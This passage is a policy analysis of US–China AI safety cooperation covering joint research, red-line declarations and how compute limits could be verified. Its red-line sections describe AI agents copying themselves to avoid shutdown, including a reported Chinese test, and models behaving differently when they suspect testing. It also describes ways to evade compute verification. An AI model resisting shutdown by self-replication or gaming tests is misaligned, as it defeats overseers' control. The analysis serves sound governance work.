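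The inventor of a safety technique can best measure its effect on a model's abilities, because it can test the technique on its own models before telling anyone. But the technique might help a rival's model more, particularly if the rival has less computing power and needs every gain. CAISI could check this by running its own hacking, biology and general ability tests on a Chinese open-weight model before and after applying the technique. Washington alone would decide whether to share the technique, so it would need to trust only its own agency's figures. Beijing could do the same with American open-weight models.

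Measurement is harder for joint research, because no one can test a technique that doesn't exist yet. The partners would have to agree on the tests at the start, repeat them at set stages on an open-weight model, and stop if performance on long tasks rose noticeably. A third country such as Singapore could run the tests if neither side trusted the other's results. Even then the result would be a range, so the rule is useful only when the safety gain is large and the capability gain is close to zero on every test.

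### How much do they already work together?

American and Chinese researchers wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in the decade to early 2025, more than any other pair of countries, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025), which used data from Georgetown University. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who studied 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025, described the period since 2022 as one of "strategic bifurcation". Joint AI work peaked in 2019 and its share of papers has fallen in recent years, according to Zhang's data, reported in The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

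The decline looks different from each country. In AI papers published up to 2021, American researchers were increasingly likely to work with Chinese ones, while Chinese researchers had become slightly less likely to work with Americans since 2017, according to *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026). China's research output grew so quickly that Americans became a smaller part of it. The same is true outside AI. Across 74 technologies, the share of China's international collaborations that involved Americans fell from more than half to a quarter in the decade to late 2025, according to Kan and Meghjani's *US-China tension fuels decoupling in tech research, study shows*.

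The figures for AI safety are older or narrower. From 2017 to 2022, when their data end, Bucknall and colleagues found that China was the most frequent foreign partner of American safety researchers, but most American safety papers had no foreign author. *Whose fairness?* (2026) counts 389 papers on AI bias with an American author, of which 13 (about 3%) were joint US–China papers and 29 were joint US–UK papers.

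The number of possible partners has grown. Researchers at Chinese organisations contributed to 6,772 English-language safety articles from 2019 to 2024, and those at American organisations to 11,829, according to Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory. Chinese output grew by 365% over the period and American output by 66%. The Observatory wrote its own definition of safety research because the field has no accepted one, so a different definition would give different totals.

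Scientists from both countries have also agreed on what to study. In April 2025, Singapore's government hosted a conference that produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, signed by 88 people from 11 countries. The paper divides the field into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening once they are in use. The signatories did not commit money or laboratories, and their broad list leaves out the hardest question, which is what rivals should study together and what separately.

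### What the rules still allow

Most of the legal barriers restrict money, technology, travel or data, and few stop an American and a Chinese professor from writing a paper together.

| Barrier | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US funding law | bilateral projects with China by NASA and the White House science office; federal grants to members of "malign" foreign talent programmes | privately funded work |
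| US export rules | showing controlled technology to a Chinese national, even inside an American laboratory | most research that scientists intend to publish |
| US visas | graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military | online work and meetings in third countries |
| Company policies | use of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from China | open-weight models |
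| Chinese data and secrecy law | sending "important" data abroad without a security review; disclosing state secrets or, since 2024, "work secrets" | published papers and public data |

The two governments also have a science and technology agreement from 1979. In December 2024 they renewed it for five years, but limited it to basic research between government agencies and excluded critical and emerging technologies. Universities can work together without the agreement, but CAISI could not rely on it for a joint AI project with a Chinese state laboratory. For such a project, the governments would have to use the new AI dialogue to agree on terms for intellectual property, data and the safety of visiting researchers.

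Choosing a Chinese partner is difficult too. Singer and others report that in February 2025 several institutions launched a network that describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, was added to the United States' trade blacklist in March. Two others have direct ties to the government, according to China Focus, so Western scientists may wonder whether a co-author is giving a personal or an official view.

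Fear probably stops more joint work than the rules do. In March 2026, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, published a handbook that appeared to ban authors at any institution on a broad American sanctions list. The organisers blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers and reversed the ban after four days. By then the China Association for Science and Technology had withdrawn travel funding and called for a boycott. Even after the reversal, it refused to count papers at that year's conference towards Chinese scientists' careers. A computer scientist at an American public university told The Wire China that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side", even though his own research is public.

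A joint project can avoid most of these obstacles by using private money, open-weight models and public code, and by meeting in a third country. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has lasted since 2019 partly because foundations, rather than either government, pay for it. But scientists working this way could not study the strongest American models, which are closed. They would have to show that their methods also work on closed models, and only the companies that own those models could run the tests.

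## What would a joint declaration of red lines change?

Scientists from the United States and China have been signing joint statements on red lines for AI since 2024, but neither government has signed them. A joint declaration by Washington and Beijing would give officials in both countries one text to cite and a reason to write matching rules at home. It would do little to stop a government that had decided to cross a line in secret. Much would also depend on the wording, because a phrase like "no uncontrolled self-replication" is hard to test a model against.

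### Who has drawn red lines so far?

"Red line" can mean a scientist's warning, a company's threshold or a state's commitment. Scientists can tell governments what AI should never do, but they can't enforce those limits. A company can promise to add safeguards or stop work when a model reaches a certain ability, but it can later move the threshold. A state can order every company on its territory to comply, and other states can hold it to its commitment.

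| Text | Who agreed to it | Did either government? |
|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, Beijing, March 2024 | Chinese and Western scientists | No |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 16 developers, including Zhipu (now Z.ai) | No |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 governments and the EU | The United States, but not China |
| Lima statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Both |
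| International Dialogues on AI Safety, Shanghai, July 2025 | Chinese and Western scientists and policy experts | No |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations | No |

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), agreed by scientists who met in Beijing, lists five things that no AI system should do. It should not copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance, seek undue power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers about any of these. The signatories wanted developers to prove that their systems would not cross the lines. The Chinese government did not sign the statement, but senior officials "expressed enthusiasm" when the scientists presented the list to them the next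 day, according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

Sixteen months later, in Shanghai, the group asked for red lines on AI systems' behavior that outsiders could verify. Its members had mostly described the dangers as future ones, but they now wrote that some existing systems had shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Fu's signature matters because she knows what Beijing will tolerate, though she no longer represents the government.

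The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, but Washington and Beijing have announced no such agreement. Yao and the Chinese company Z.ai signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not on its list of organisations. The campaign endorses no particular red line and offers only examples, which made it easier for many people to sign.

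Companies have made more detailed commitments than governments. At Seoul, 16 developers promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and several have since published frameworks that link dangerous abilities to stronger security or a pause in deployment, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). The governments at Seoul promised only to work together on identifying such thresholds, according to Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*.

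Chinese developers have similar frameworks. The one by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI treats red lines as unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings. No model crossed a red line in its first round of tests, according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Z.ai and Concordia AI adapted the scheme for open-weight models in November 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) recommends more cautious triggers before release because a developer can't withdraw the model afterwards. These frameworks are voluntary.

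The Chinese government's own language is much looser. At the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, the chair called for countries to "secure the bottom line of security" and keep AI under human control (WAIC, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, 2026). A company could not tell from this wording whether it had crossed a line. The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons is still the only red line that both governments have published in matching words.

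### How a declaration can work without inspectors

Like the naval rules of behaviour, a joint declaration would give each side a standard to cite when complaining about the other. If a Chinese company's agent copied itself onto American servers today, Beijing could say that nobody had forbidden it. With a declaration in place, the two sides would instead argue about whether the copying had happened and what the company had done about it.

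Officials could also use the declaration at home. CAISI could cite it when asking for money to test for self-replication. China's standards writers could turn it into a test, and they already have some of what they need, since a large state-backed testing institution recently added frontier risks to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Neither government could borrow much from other countries' laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that those countries' rules mostly restrict what people do with AI, while the international debate on red lines is mostly about what a model can do.

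A public promise also makes it more damaging for a government to cross the line openly, because doing so embarrasses its own leader and gives the other side an excuse to do the same. But this deters a government only if other people would see the breach, and if crossing the line isn't worth the embarrassment.

In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union each declared that it did not intend to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and the United Nations General Assembly welcomed the declarations. Although neither side could inspect the other's satellites, they wrote the promise into the Outer Space Treaty four years later, and there is no public evidence that any country has broken it. They gave up little, because missiles on the ground were cheaper and easier to control. The wording also left room for the Soviet Union to test a missile that would enter orbit and come down before completing a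 full circle, which Washington decided in 1967 did not break the rule.

The Global Call cites the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, as proof that rivals can cooperate, but it is a weak example. The convention is binding, which should make it stronger than a declaration, but it has no inspectors either. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Washington accused Moscow of breaking the treaty. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the programme continued for more than a decade. The treaty gave Washington grounds for its complaint but did not stop the work, which was easy to hide and which Soviet generals thought valuable.

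A red line against AI that copies itself beyond its operator's control looks like the promise about orbit, because no government gains from such an agent. A line against AI that improves itself looks more like the ban on biological weapons, because the work happens inside private data centres and could give one country a decisive lead. The Beijing scientists put copying and improving in the same sentence. The two governments should separate them, or their doubts about self-improvement will weaken a promise they could keep about copying.

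### Turning "no uncontrolled self-replication" into a rule

The scientists' wording is a poor starting point for a regulator. Under it, no system should be "able to" copy itself without human approval and assistance. The Global Call's example would ban systems "capable of" replicating without human authorisation. Both would apply to systems that could copy themselves, even if they never do. Any competent agent built on an open-weight model might be covered, because its weights are public and it can download them. Such a ban could therefore outlaw much of the Chinese AI industry's output and some American models.

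A ban on the act would be narrower and easier to accept. The rule below illustrates what the governments would need to write.

| Part | Possible rule | Where the two sides could disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A system starts a working copy of itself on a computer its operator has not authorised, and the operator cannot promptly stop the copy | Does "itself" mean the agent's software, the model's weights, or both? |
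| Indicator | In a sealed test, the system completes every step of copying itself when testers tell it to | Is an ability a warning sign if the system uses it only on instruction? |
| Test | 100 attempts at an ordinary task on a sealed network, during which the system learns that it will be shut down | Does the developer's own test count? |
| Response | After the indicator, add controls and tell the developer's own government. After a breach, shut the system down and tell the other government within hours | Who can order the shutdown, and what happens if the weights are public? |

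The question of what counts as an AI copying "itself" has already come up in practice. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a Chinese test in which an agent whose service was being shut down started a new copy of that service. If the model's weights stay on a company's server and the agent copies only the program that calls them, the company can stop every copy by cutting off access. If the agent also copies the weights, no one can stop every copy that way. A sensible rule would treat copying the weights as a breach and copying only the program as a warning. It would also exempt the copying that cloud services do automatically when they get busy.

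The indicator and the test measure different things. Testers find out whether a model can copy itself by telling it to, and whether it will do so without being told by giving it an unrelated task and threatening to shut it down. A government needs to know both, because criminals could tell a model to copy itself.

A system could also pass a test and then cross a red line in use. If it never copies itself in 100 independent attempts, its true rate of copying could still be as high as about 3%. A company that ran it 10,000 times a day could see up to about 300 breaches daily. Testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a breach to be confident that the rate was below one in 10,000. Even then, they would be assuming that the system behaves the same way when it suspects it is being tested, which is why the Beijing scientists added their red line on deception.

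The two countries differ most in how they could respond to a crossed red line. In the US, the company would decide whether to shut a system down, unless Congress gave CAISI or another agency the power to order it. Beijing already has more control over its companies. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a Chinese report on standards for AI agents that includes limits on autonomy and "system intervention mechanisms". A 72-hour reporting window like New York's, which GCSP proposes as the general standard, is far too long for software that can copy itself in minutes.

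Open-weight models would be harder to agree on. American officials could say that these models need a stricter line because other people can remove their safeguards. Chinese officials could respond by citing the framework by Tse and colleagues, who don't list loss of control among the risks that open release makes worse because they see no substantial evidence that it does. Both positions are reasonable, and more testing might settle the matter.

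The most dangerous ambiguity is in the word "uncontrolled". Suppose a military hacking unit releases an agent that copies itself across the other country's networks on an officer's order. The sender would say that a human had approved every copy, even though the victim had no way to stop the software spreading through its power companies and hospitals. Both the Beijing scientists' wording and the Global Call's would permit this. The governments could remove the ambiguity by counting any copy on another country's computers as a breach, whoever ordered it, but both countries' intelligence services would object.

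Some AI researchers doubt that any wording can work. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants disagreed about red lines, and even supporters saw problems. One said that as a line becomes more concrete, it becomes "more decoupled" from the danger people worry about. The rule above has this problem, because it would miss an agent that gained power without copying itself. A vague line would fail too, since each government could interpret it to suit itself.

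### Now, or after trust has grown?

Triolo would define red lines now, while MacCarthy and Schonander would wait until the two countries trust each other more. The argument for waiting is that once officials discuss limits, they start to bargain, each side suspects the other of trying to slow it down, and useful exchanges about testing may suffer. One of the researchers interviewed warned that red lines drawn too early could hold back beneficial development.

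The case for starting now is that drafting is slow and AI is advancing quickly. A working group could spend months defining "itself" alone. Waiting for trust may also not work, because the two sides may need to make an agreement and keep it before they trust each other.

MacCarthy and Schonander say the dialogue should not aim even for shared norms, but they recommend the Lima statement as a model for any understandings that emerge. In their account, Biden and Xi negotiated only when and where to announce the policy, because each already intended to follow it. Leaders could announce other red lines in the same way, though MacCarthy and Schonander may not have meant to suggest this. A line against uncontrolled copying could be announced this way if both governments already wanted it, whereas a line against self-improving AI would need the trust that MacCarthy and Schonander are waiting for.

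Some Western visitors to China think the two countries share an interest in preventing loss of control. Steven Kelly, Mark Beall and Karson Elmgren, two former American national security officials and a researcher, spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026. In *Ahead of Beijing* (2026), they describe loss of control as "common cause", report a basis for structured dialogue, and say that accepting this is a strategic choice, not a concession. However, they had travelled to make that argument, and people who attend such meetings are more likely to agree with it. They also don't name the officials they met or say what those officials would sign.

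Other evidence from China is mixed. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, warned that summer that AI in charge of its own training could escape human control. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about loss of control in China's safety framework of September 2025. But a major state-affiliated think tank ranked the risk a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to arise soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The scientists also shifted their focus to hacking and biological misuse at their London meeting in spring 2026, and warned that non-state groups with little skill could gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

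Scientists could do most of the drafting before either president had to commit. Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that researchers from both countries can decide which abilities to test and what evidence to require, but accepts that politics will still affect where the lines are drawn. A technical group could begin with the two meanings of "itself" and run the same sealed test on one open-weight model in each country. If the results matched, the leaders would have a definition that both sides had already used.

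## Which measures need verification, and what can be verified today?

A joint measure needs verification if a government could gain an advantage by breaking it in secret.

| Need for checking | Measures | What a secret breach would gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | talks and shared terms; notice of incidents; exchange of testing methods; repair of open-source software; human control of nuclear launches | little or nothing |
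| Some checking helps | reported test scores; a red line on uncontrolled self-copying; a promise not to hack hospitals | a better reputation, or an option for wartime |
| Fails without checking | limits on the size of training runs, on the use of dangerous models or on the number of chips; a red line on self-improving AI | a lead over the other side |

A government would gain little by hiding an accident from the incident channel, but secretly training a larger model than an agreement allows could give it a lead in hacking or weapons design. Its rival would expect this and either cheat too or refuse to sign. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that an agreement is unlikely to change much if nobody can detect a breach.

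Verification does not have to be perfect. A calculating government will keep its promise if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of detection, is larger than the gain from cheating. The penalty has to be more than twice the gain if inspectors detect half of all breaches, and more than ten times the gain if they detect one in ten. Neither Washington nor Beijing could easily threaten the other with a penalty ten times worse than losing the lead in AI.

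Test scores belong in the middle group because a company could inflate its own model's scores, but others can often find out. CAISI can repeat the test on any open-weight model. Checking a closed model requires its owner's help, but the owner may not have to reveal its secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes one method, which uses a feature of some chips called Confidential Computing to let one party test another's model without either seeing the other's data. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software.

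Harack and colleagues rated whether states could verify several kinds of agreement today and after five years of serious effort. They rated sharing knowledge about AI risks as verifiable in both cases, as long as the sender could tolerate some misuse of the knowledge. Rules on what data centres compute were rated "no" today and "yes" after five years. Rules on AI-enabled weapons improved only from "very limited" to "limited", because verification would require militaries to reveal too much. The five years would start only when governments committed money and access.

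### What a large training run looks like from outside

Of the limits that need checking, a cap on training is the easiest to check, because a large training run needs a lot of chips and electricity. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations on chips that each deliver about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, achieves in practice.

- The run needs 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 4 × 10¹⁴ = 1.25 × 10¹² seconds of work by one chip.
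- A hundred days have 8.64 million seconds, so finishing in that time takes about 145,000 chips.
- Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts once its share of the server and the cooling is included, so the site needs roughly 200 megawatts.

That is the output of a small power station, and satellites can detect the building, its power lines and its heat. Newer chips would need less electricity for the same work, but a frontier run would still take many thousands of them.

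A government could try to hide the run by spreading it across 29 sites with 5,000 chips each. Each site would draw about 7 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a data centre. Training across distant sites is harder than training in one building, but Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that it is becoming practical enough that inspectors would need to watch even fairly small data centres. If the government hid only 10,000 chips, the same run would take almost four years.

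Other activities leave far less visible evidence. In distillation, a small model learns from the answers of a large one. If training the small model takes 10²⁴ operations, 290 chips drawing about 0.4 megawatts could finish it in 100 days. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists distillation as one of several ways around a cap on training. A developer can also improve an existing model with a little extra training, enlarge it after the first run, or let it compute for longer each time someone uses it.

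A misuse test may need only a few servers for a few days, so outsiders could not tell from a company's electricity bill whether it had run the test it promised or hidden a bad result.

Software inside a nuclear command system might run on a single computer in a bunker, where no satellite could show whether it filters radar signals or recommends targets. No military would let a rival read the code. The Lima promise can hold without verification because neither side gains by breaking it. A ban on using AI to select nuclear targets would have to rely largely on trust.

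### What each method can catch

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four questions. Did the company do the computing it declared? Did that computing follow the rules? Did the declared data centres also do undeclared computing? Do undeclared data centres exist? A cheater needs to evade only the weakest check. If inspectors would detect 90% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden data centres, a government that wanted to cheat would build a hidden data centre.

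| Method | What it detects | Main way round it | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | chips that disappear between factory and data centre | using smuggled chips, or chips sold before the register began | trade records do; a full register needs engineering |
| Location check | a chip outside the place its owner claims | stealing the chip's secret key | parts do; needs engineering |
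| Inspection | undeclared chips or rooms at a known site | using a site that inspectors don't know about | yes, if inspectors get access |
| Network monitoring | chips that are training a model together | encryption, or training that exchanges little data | early designs only |
| Power monitoring | large amounts of computing | disguising one kind of work as another | yes, for rough estimates |
| Re-running part of a computation | a false account of how a company trained a model | faking the records, or never declaring the run | research prototypes |
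| Interviews and whistleblowers | any breach that many people know about | using a small, loyal team | yes |

### Finding the chips

A register would give every advanced chip an identity number and track it from the factory until it is destroyed, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium. Fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023, according to Ansari, so counting chips at the source is realistic. Inspectors could then check a random sample instead of every chip. If 1% of the 145,000 chips in the example were missing, a check of 299 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Chips bought before the register began would be harder to trace.

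In a location check, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds must come from within 750 kilometres. A chip that is supposed to be in Singapore but is in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. One proposal that Ansari cites would need a few dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

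Scher and Thiergart note that someone who extracted the chip's key could fake its location, for example by giving the key to a computer in Singapore that answers in the chip's place. A successful check also shows only where the chip is, not whether its owner is using it for a banned training run.

### Watching what the chips do

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, look for hidden rooms and install cameras that show if anyone moves the equipment. This needs no new technology, but the host has to let the inspectors in. Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often replace technical methods that aren't ready. But counting chips doesn't show what they are computing.

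The traffic between the chips would help answer that. Chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. A device on the cables could record a random sample of the traffic, which the checker could compare with the work the company had declared.

A simpler approach would restrict the cables that connect chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and an outside link that is fast enough for text but too slow for efficient training. This becomes less effective as developers find ways to train with less communication. According to Ansari, startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though those models are small by frontier standards.

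Power readings are easier to collect, since data centres already have meters. In one study that Ansari cites, software used power consumption, network traffic and chip activity to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The study did not include anyone trying to disguise their work. No one has published an estimate of how often software would mistake other work, such as a climate simulation, for AI training if it had only power readings.

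Even untampered readings have a margin of error, and at a large site a small error can hide a lot of computing. If the readings were accurate to within 5%, the operator of the data centre in the example could hide 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations over 100 days. That is more than twice the threshold above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

### Repeating part of the work

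Re-running part of the training tests whether a company trained a model as it said. During training, the company saves a copy of the model at regular intervals and gives the checker a short code calculated from each copy. The code reveals nothing about the model, but it would no longer match if the company changed the copy later. The checker then picks some intervals at random and repeats the training for each one, starting from the copy saved at its beginning and using the declared data and software. If the company was honest, the result should be very close to the next saved copy. Repeating 1% of the example run would occupy about 1,450 chips for 100 days.

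Neither government would let the other take those copies home. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard, and that can process secret data without showing it to either. They say that a realistic plan for such a site still needs research.

A dishonest company might invent a series of copies of a model without doing the training, and researchers have not finished developing tests for such fakes. Re-running training also can't reveal a run the company never declared, so the checker would need power readings. If the declared work accounted for only 80% of the electricity used, the company would have to explain the rest.

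### Asking the people involved

Many people work on a frontier model, and any of them could report a breach deliberately or reveal one by contradicting a colleague in an interview. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini named 1,254, and a data centre also needs builders, electricians and guards. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that governments copy the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher would also consider offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

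A government can reduce the risk of leaks by choosing a few trusted people and watching them closely. Beijing also seems unlikely to let Washington pay Chinese engineers to report on their employers, and Washington seems unlikely to accept the reverse. The two countries are more likely to rely on their intelligence agencies, which don't need the other side's permission.

### Six layers and the work they still need

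In July 2025, Baker and colleagues combined these methods into a six-layer scheme, which RAND published as a working paper before peer review. Three layers are technical: security features built into AI chips, devices that tap the network, and sensors such as power meters, supported by re-running. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer should be able to answer all four of the checker's questions on its own, so that the others can still do so if one fails.

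If each layer had a 30% chance of detecting a breach, six fully independent layers would together detect 88% of breaches, and the three that rely on people would alone detect 66%. The real figures would be lower because some layers would share weaknesses. For example, a security service that frightens whistleblowers into silence can also tell staff what to say in interviews.

Baker and colleagues think the layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, although nobody knows how well they would work. For the technical layers, they list 11 main problems to solve, from designing tamper-proof server cases to detecting fake training records, and report that most were receiving little or no work in early 2025. They don't say how many years these layers need.

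The security features inside chips are the least ready for use in verification. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of these features. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after making the chip. Replacing 4 million chips, about as many as Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If manufacturers started developing them in January 2027, such chips would become common between mid-2032 and 2035.

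Devices outside the chip could be quicker. Harack and colleagues think designing, building and installing them might take as little as several months of focused work. But Baker and colleagues expect the best network taps to require new hardware beside the chips, and precise checks might need a device for each of millions of chips. Several months seems plausible for a trial at one site, but not for all the data centres in either country.

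The delay matters because a register is easiest to run while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips. Ansari warns that this period may end before the methods are ready. As China's own chip industry grows, a register based on factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States will cover a smaller share of the chips that Chinese companies use.

### Why research is harder to see than training

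Even perfect control of large training runs would not cover better algorithms, which reduce the computing that training needs. If they cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, the example run would need 48,000 chips after one year and 16,000 after two. A fixed cap on operations would therefore permit stronger models every year, and a secret project would have fewer chips to hide.

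Scher's June 2026 paper examines how governments could verify compliance with a ban on some kinds of AI research. Scher works at MIRI, which campaigns for such limits, and a research ban goes far beyond anything in the September texts. The paper is still useful because it shows that algorithmic research leaves little for inspectors to find.

The best evidence is an earlier study, cited by Scher, of the algorithms behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the innovations. Eight such chips draw around 11 kilowatts, as much as a home charger for an electric car. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. A finished idea is even easier to hide, since a researcher can explain it to a colleague in conversation.

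Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so secret researchers would still eventually want a big data centre to test their methods, and the known ones would be monitored. Scher suggests that inspectors review the training software used there for undeclared methods, preferably with automated tools that protect trade secrets. This would stop a hidden team from using its discoveries on monitored chips. It would fail if the team also had a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem for any agreement of this kind.

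Scher compares 28 methods and expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best at finding secret projects. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people worldwide could contribute to frontier research, which makes them easier to monitor than small groups of chips. That advantage will shrink if AI systems take over most of the research, because projects will then need fewer people who could reveal them.

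### Who would let the inspectors in?

Most verification methods that work today require spies or foreign inspectors in data centres. Researchers are developing technical methods partly to avoid relying on them, because a data centre can contain a company's most valuable model, its customers' private messages and a military's secret projects. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which led Harack and colleagues' work, notes that a verification scheme might be reasonable for road traffic data but impractical for state secrets. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment now, so that inspections would be less dangerous later.

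*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post by amodo, argues that verification technology made nuclear cooperation possible and could let the US and China slow AI development without naive trust. But the first US–Soviet limits on nuclear missiles relied largely on satellites, which could count launch silos without permission. Washington and Moscow didn't agree to extensive inspections of each other's missile sites until 1987. Satellites can find a 200-megawatt building, but they can't see what the chips inside are computing.

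Beijing has more reason to refuse inspections while it is behind the United States. A full count would show how many advanced chips Chinese companies have and which of those chips were imported in breach of American export controls. A chip register meant to support an agreement could therefore help Washington enforce those controls.

Secrecy can also make a weaker country look stronger. In 1955, the Soviet Union rejected President Eisenhower's proposal to let each country's aircraft photograph the other's territory. It had far fewer long-range bombers than Washington feared. China's leaders may be making a similar calculation, although they haven't said so. Cai has ruled out intrusive audits of model weights and training data.

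Beijing is suspicious of American equipment too. In July 2025, the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking for exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The suspicion would be hard to remove because, according to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Washington would have the same difficulty with a Huawei chip.

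If weakness is the main reason for China's secrecy, Beijing may become more willing to accept inspections as it catches up. By then, though, it may be making so many of its own chips that inspectors would struggle to count them.

American companies have more to lose from inspections because their models are ahead. A network tap works only if the traffic is unencrypted or the inspector has the key, but companies need strong encryption to protect their models from theft, including by Chinese spies. Stronger security features can also slow chips down, and one hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that it was "very difficult" to persuade chip companies to accept that.

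Some designs would also let a government switch off chips used to break the rules. Nvidia publicly opposed built-in "kill switches" in August 2025, and Ansari expects many countries to reject a system that gives one government such power. An agreement could omit this feature, since inspectors can detect a breach without being able to switch off the chips.

Verification might eventually help the companies by making stricter safety rules less risky for them. Baker and colleagues note that technology lobbyists in Washington have argued that such rules would hand China the lead. This argument would be weaker if American officials could see whether Chinese companies were following the same rules. But the companies would have to accept the equipment and the inspectors before they knew whether the system worked.

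A trial would be easiest if it exposed no secrets to either side. The two governments could put a few hundred chips in a third country, train a model from public data with published software, and let each side try to cheat while the other tried to catch it. Baker and colleagues recommend pilots and deliberate attacks of this kind before the verification equipment is mass-produced.

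## Which measures survive export controls and the chip dispute?

Measures that involve only communication or promises survive best. Incident notices, promises about nuclear launches and discussions of test methods need no chips, model weights or access to the other side's models, so a new export rule can't block them. Joint computing, shared tests on closed American models and limits on training all depend on things that Washington now restricts. Beijing could still suspend any measure in protest, as it suspended the MMCA talks in 2022, but in 2026 it kept talking about AI while objecting to new chip controls.

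### What each side restricts

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China but licenses some older ones. Until January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes American export controls, normally refused licences for Nvidia's H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that policy with case-by-case review. To qualify, a seller may ship China no more than half as many units as it ships to American customers. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment, and the buyer must keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

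Few Chinese companies seem to want the H200 on these terms. Bessent said on 20 November that it was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that he saw "a paucity of orders", according to The Straits Times. He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips. The conditions may also put buyers off, especially if they already suspect that American chips contain backdoors.

Chinese companies could also get around the sales ban by renting American chips in other countries' data centres. On 16 November, BIS moved to restrict this by requiring a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100 or H200 chips, while VOA's *US moves to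 restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Both figures can be right, since newer chips are faster. At the speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s would take about 53 years to finish a frontier training run, so the rule applies to far less computing power than frontier training needs.

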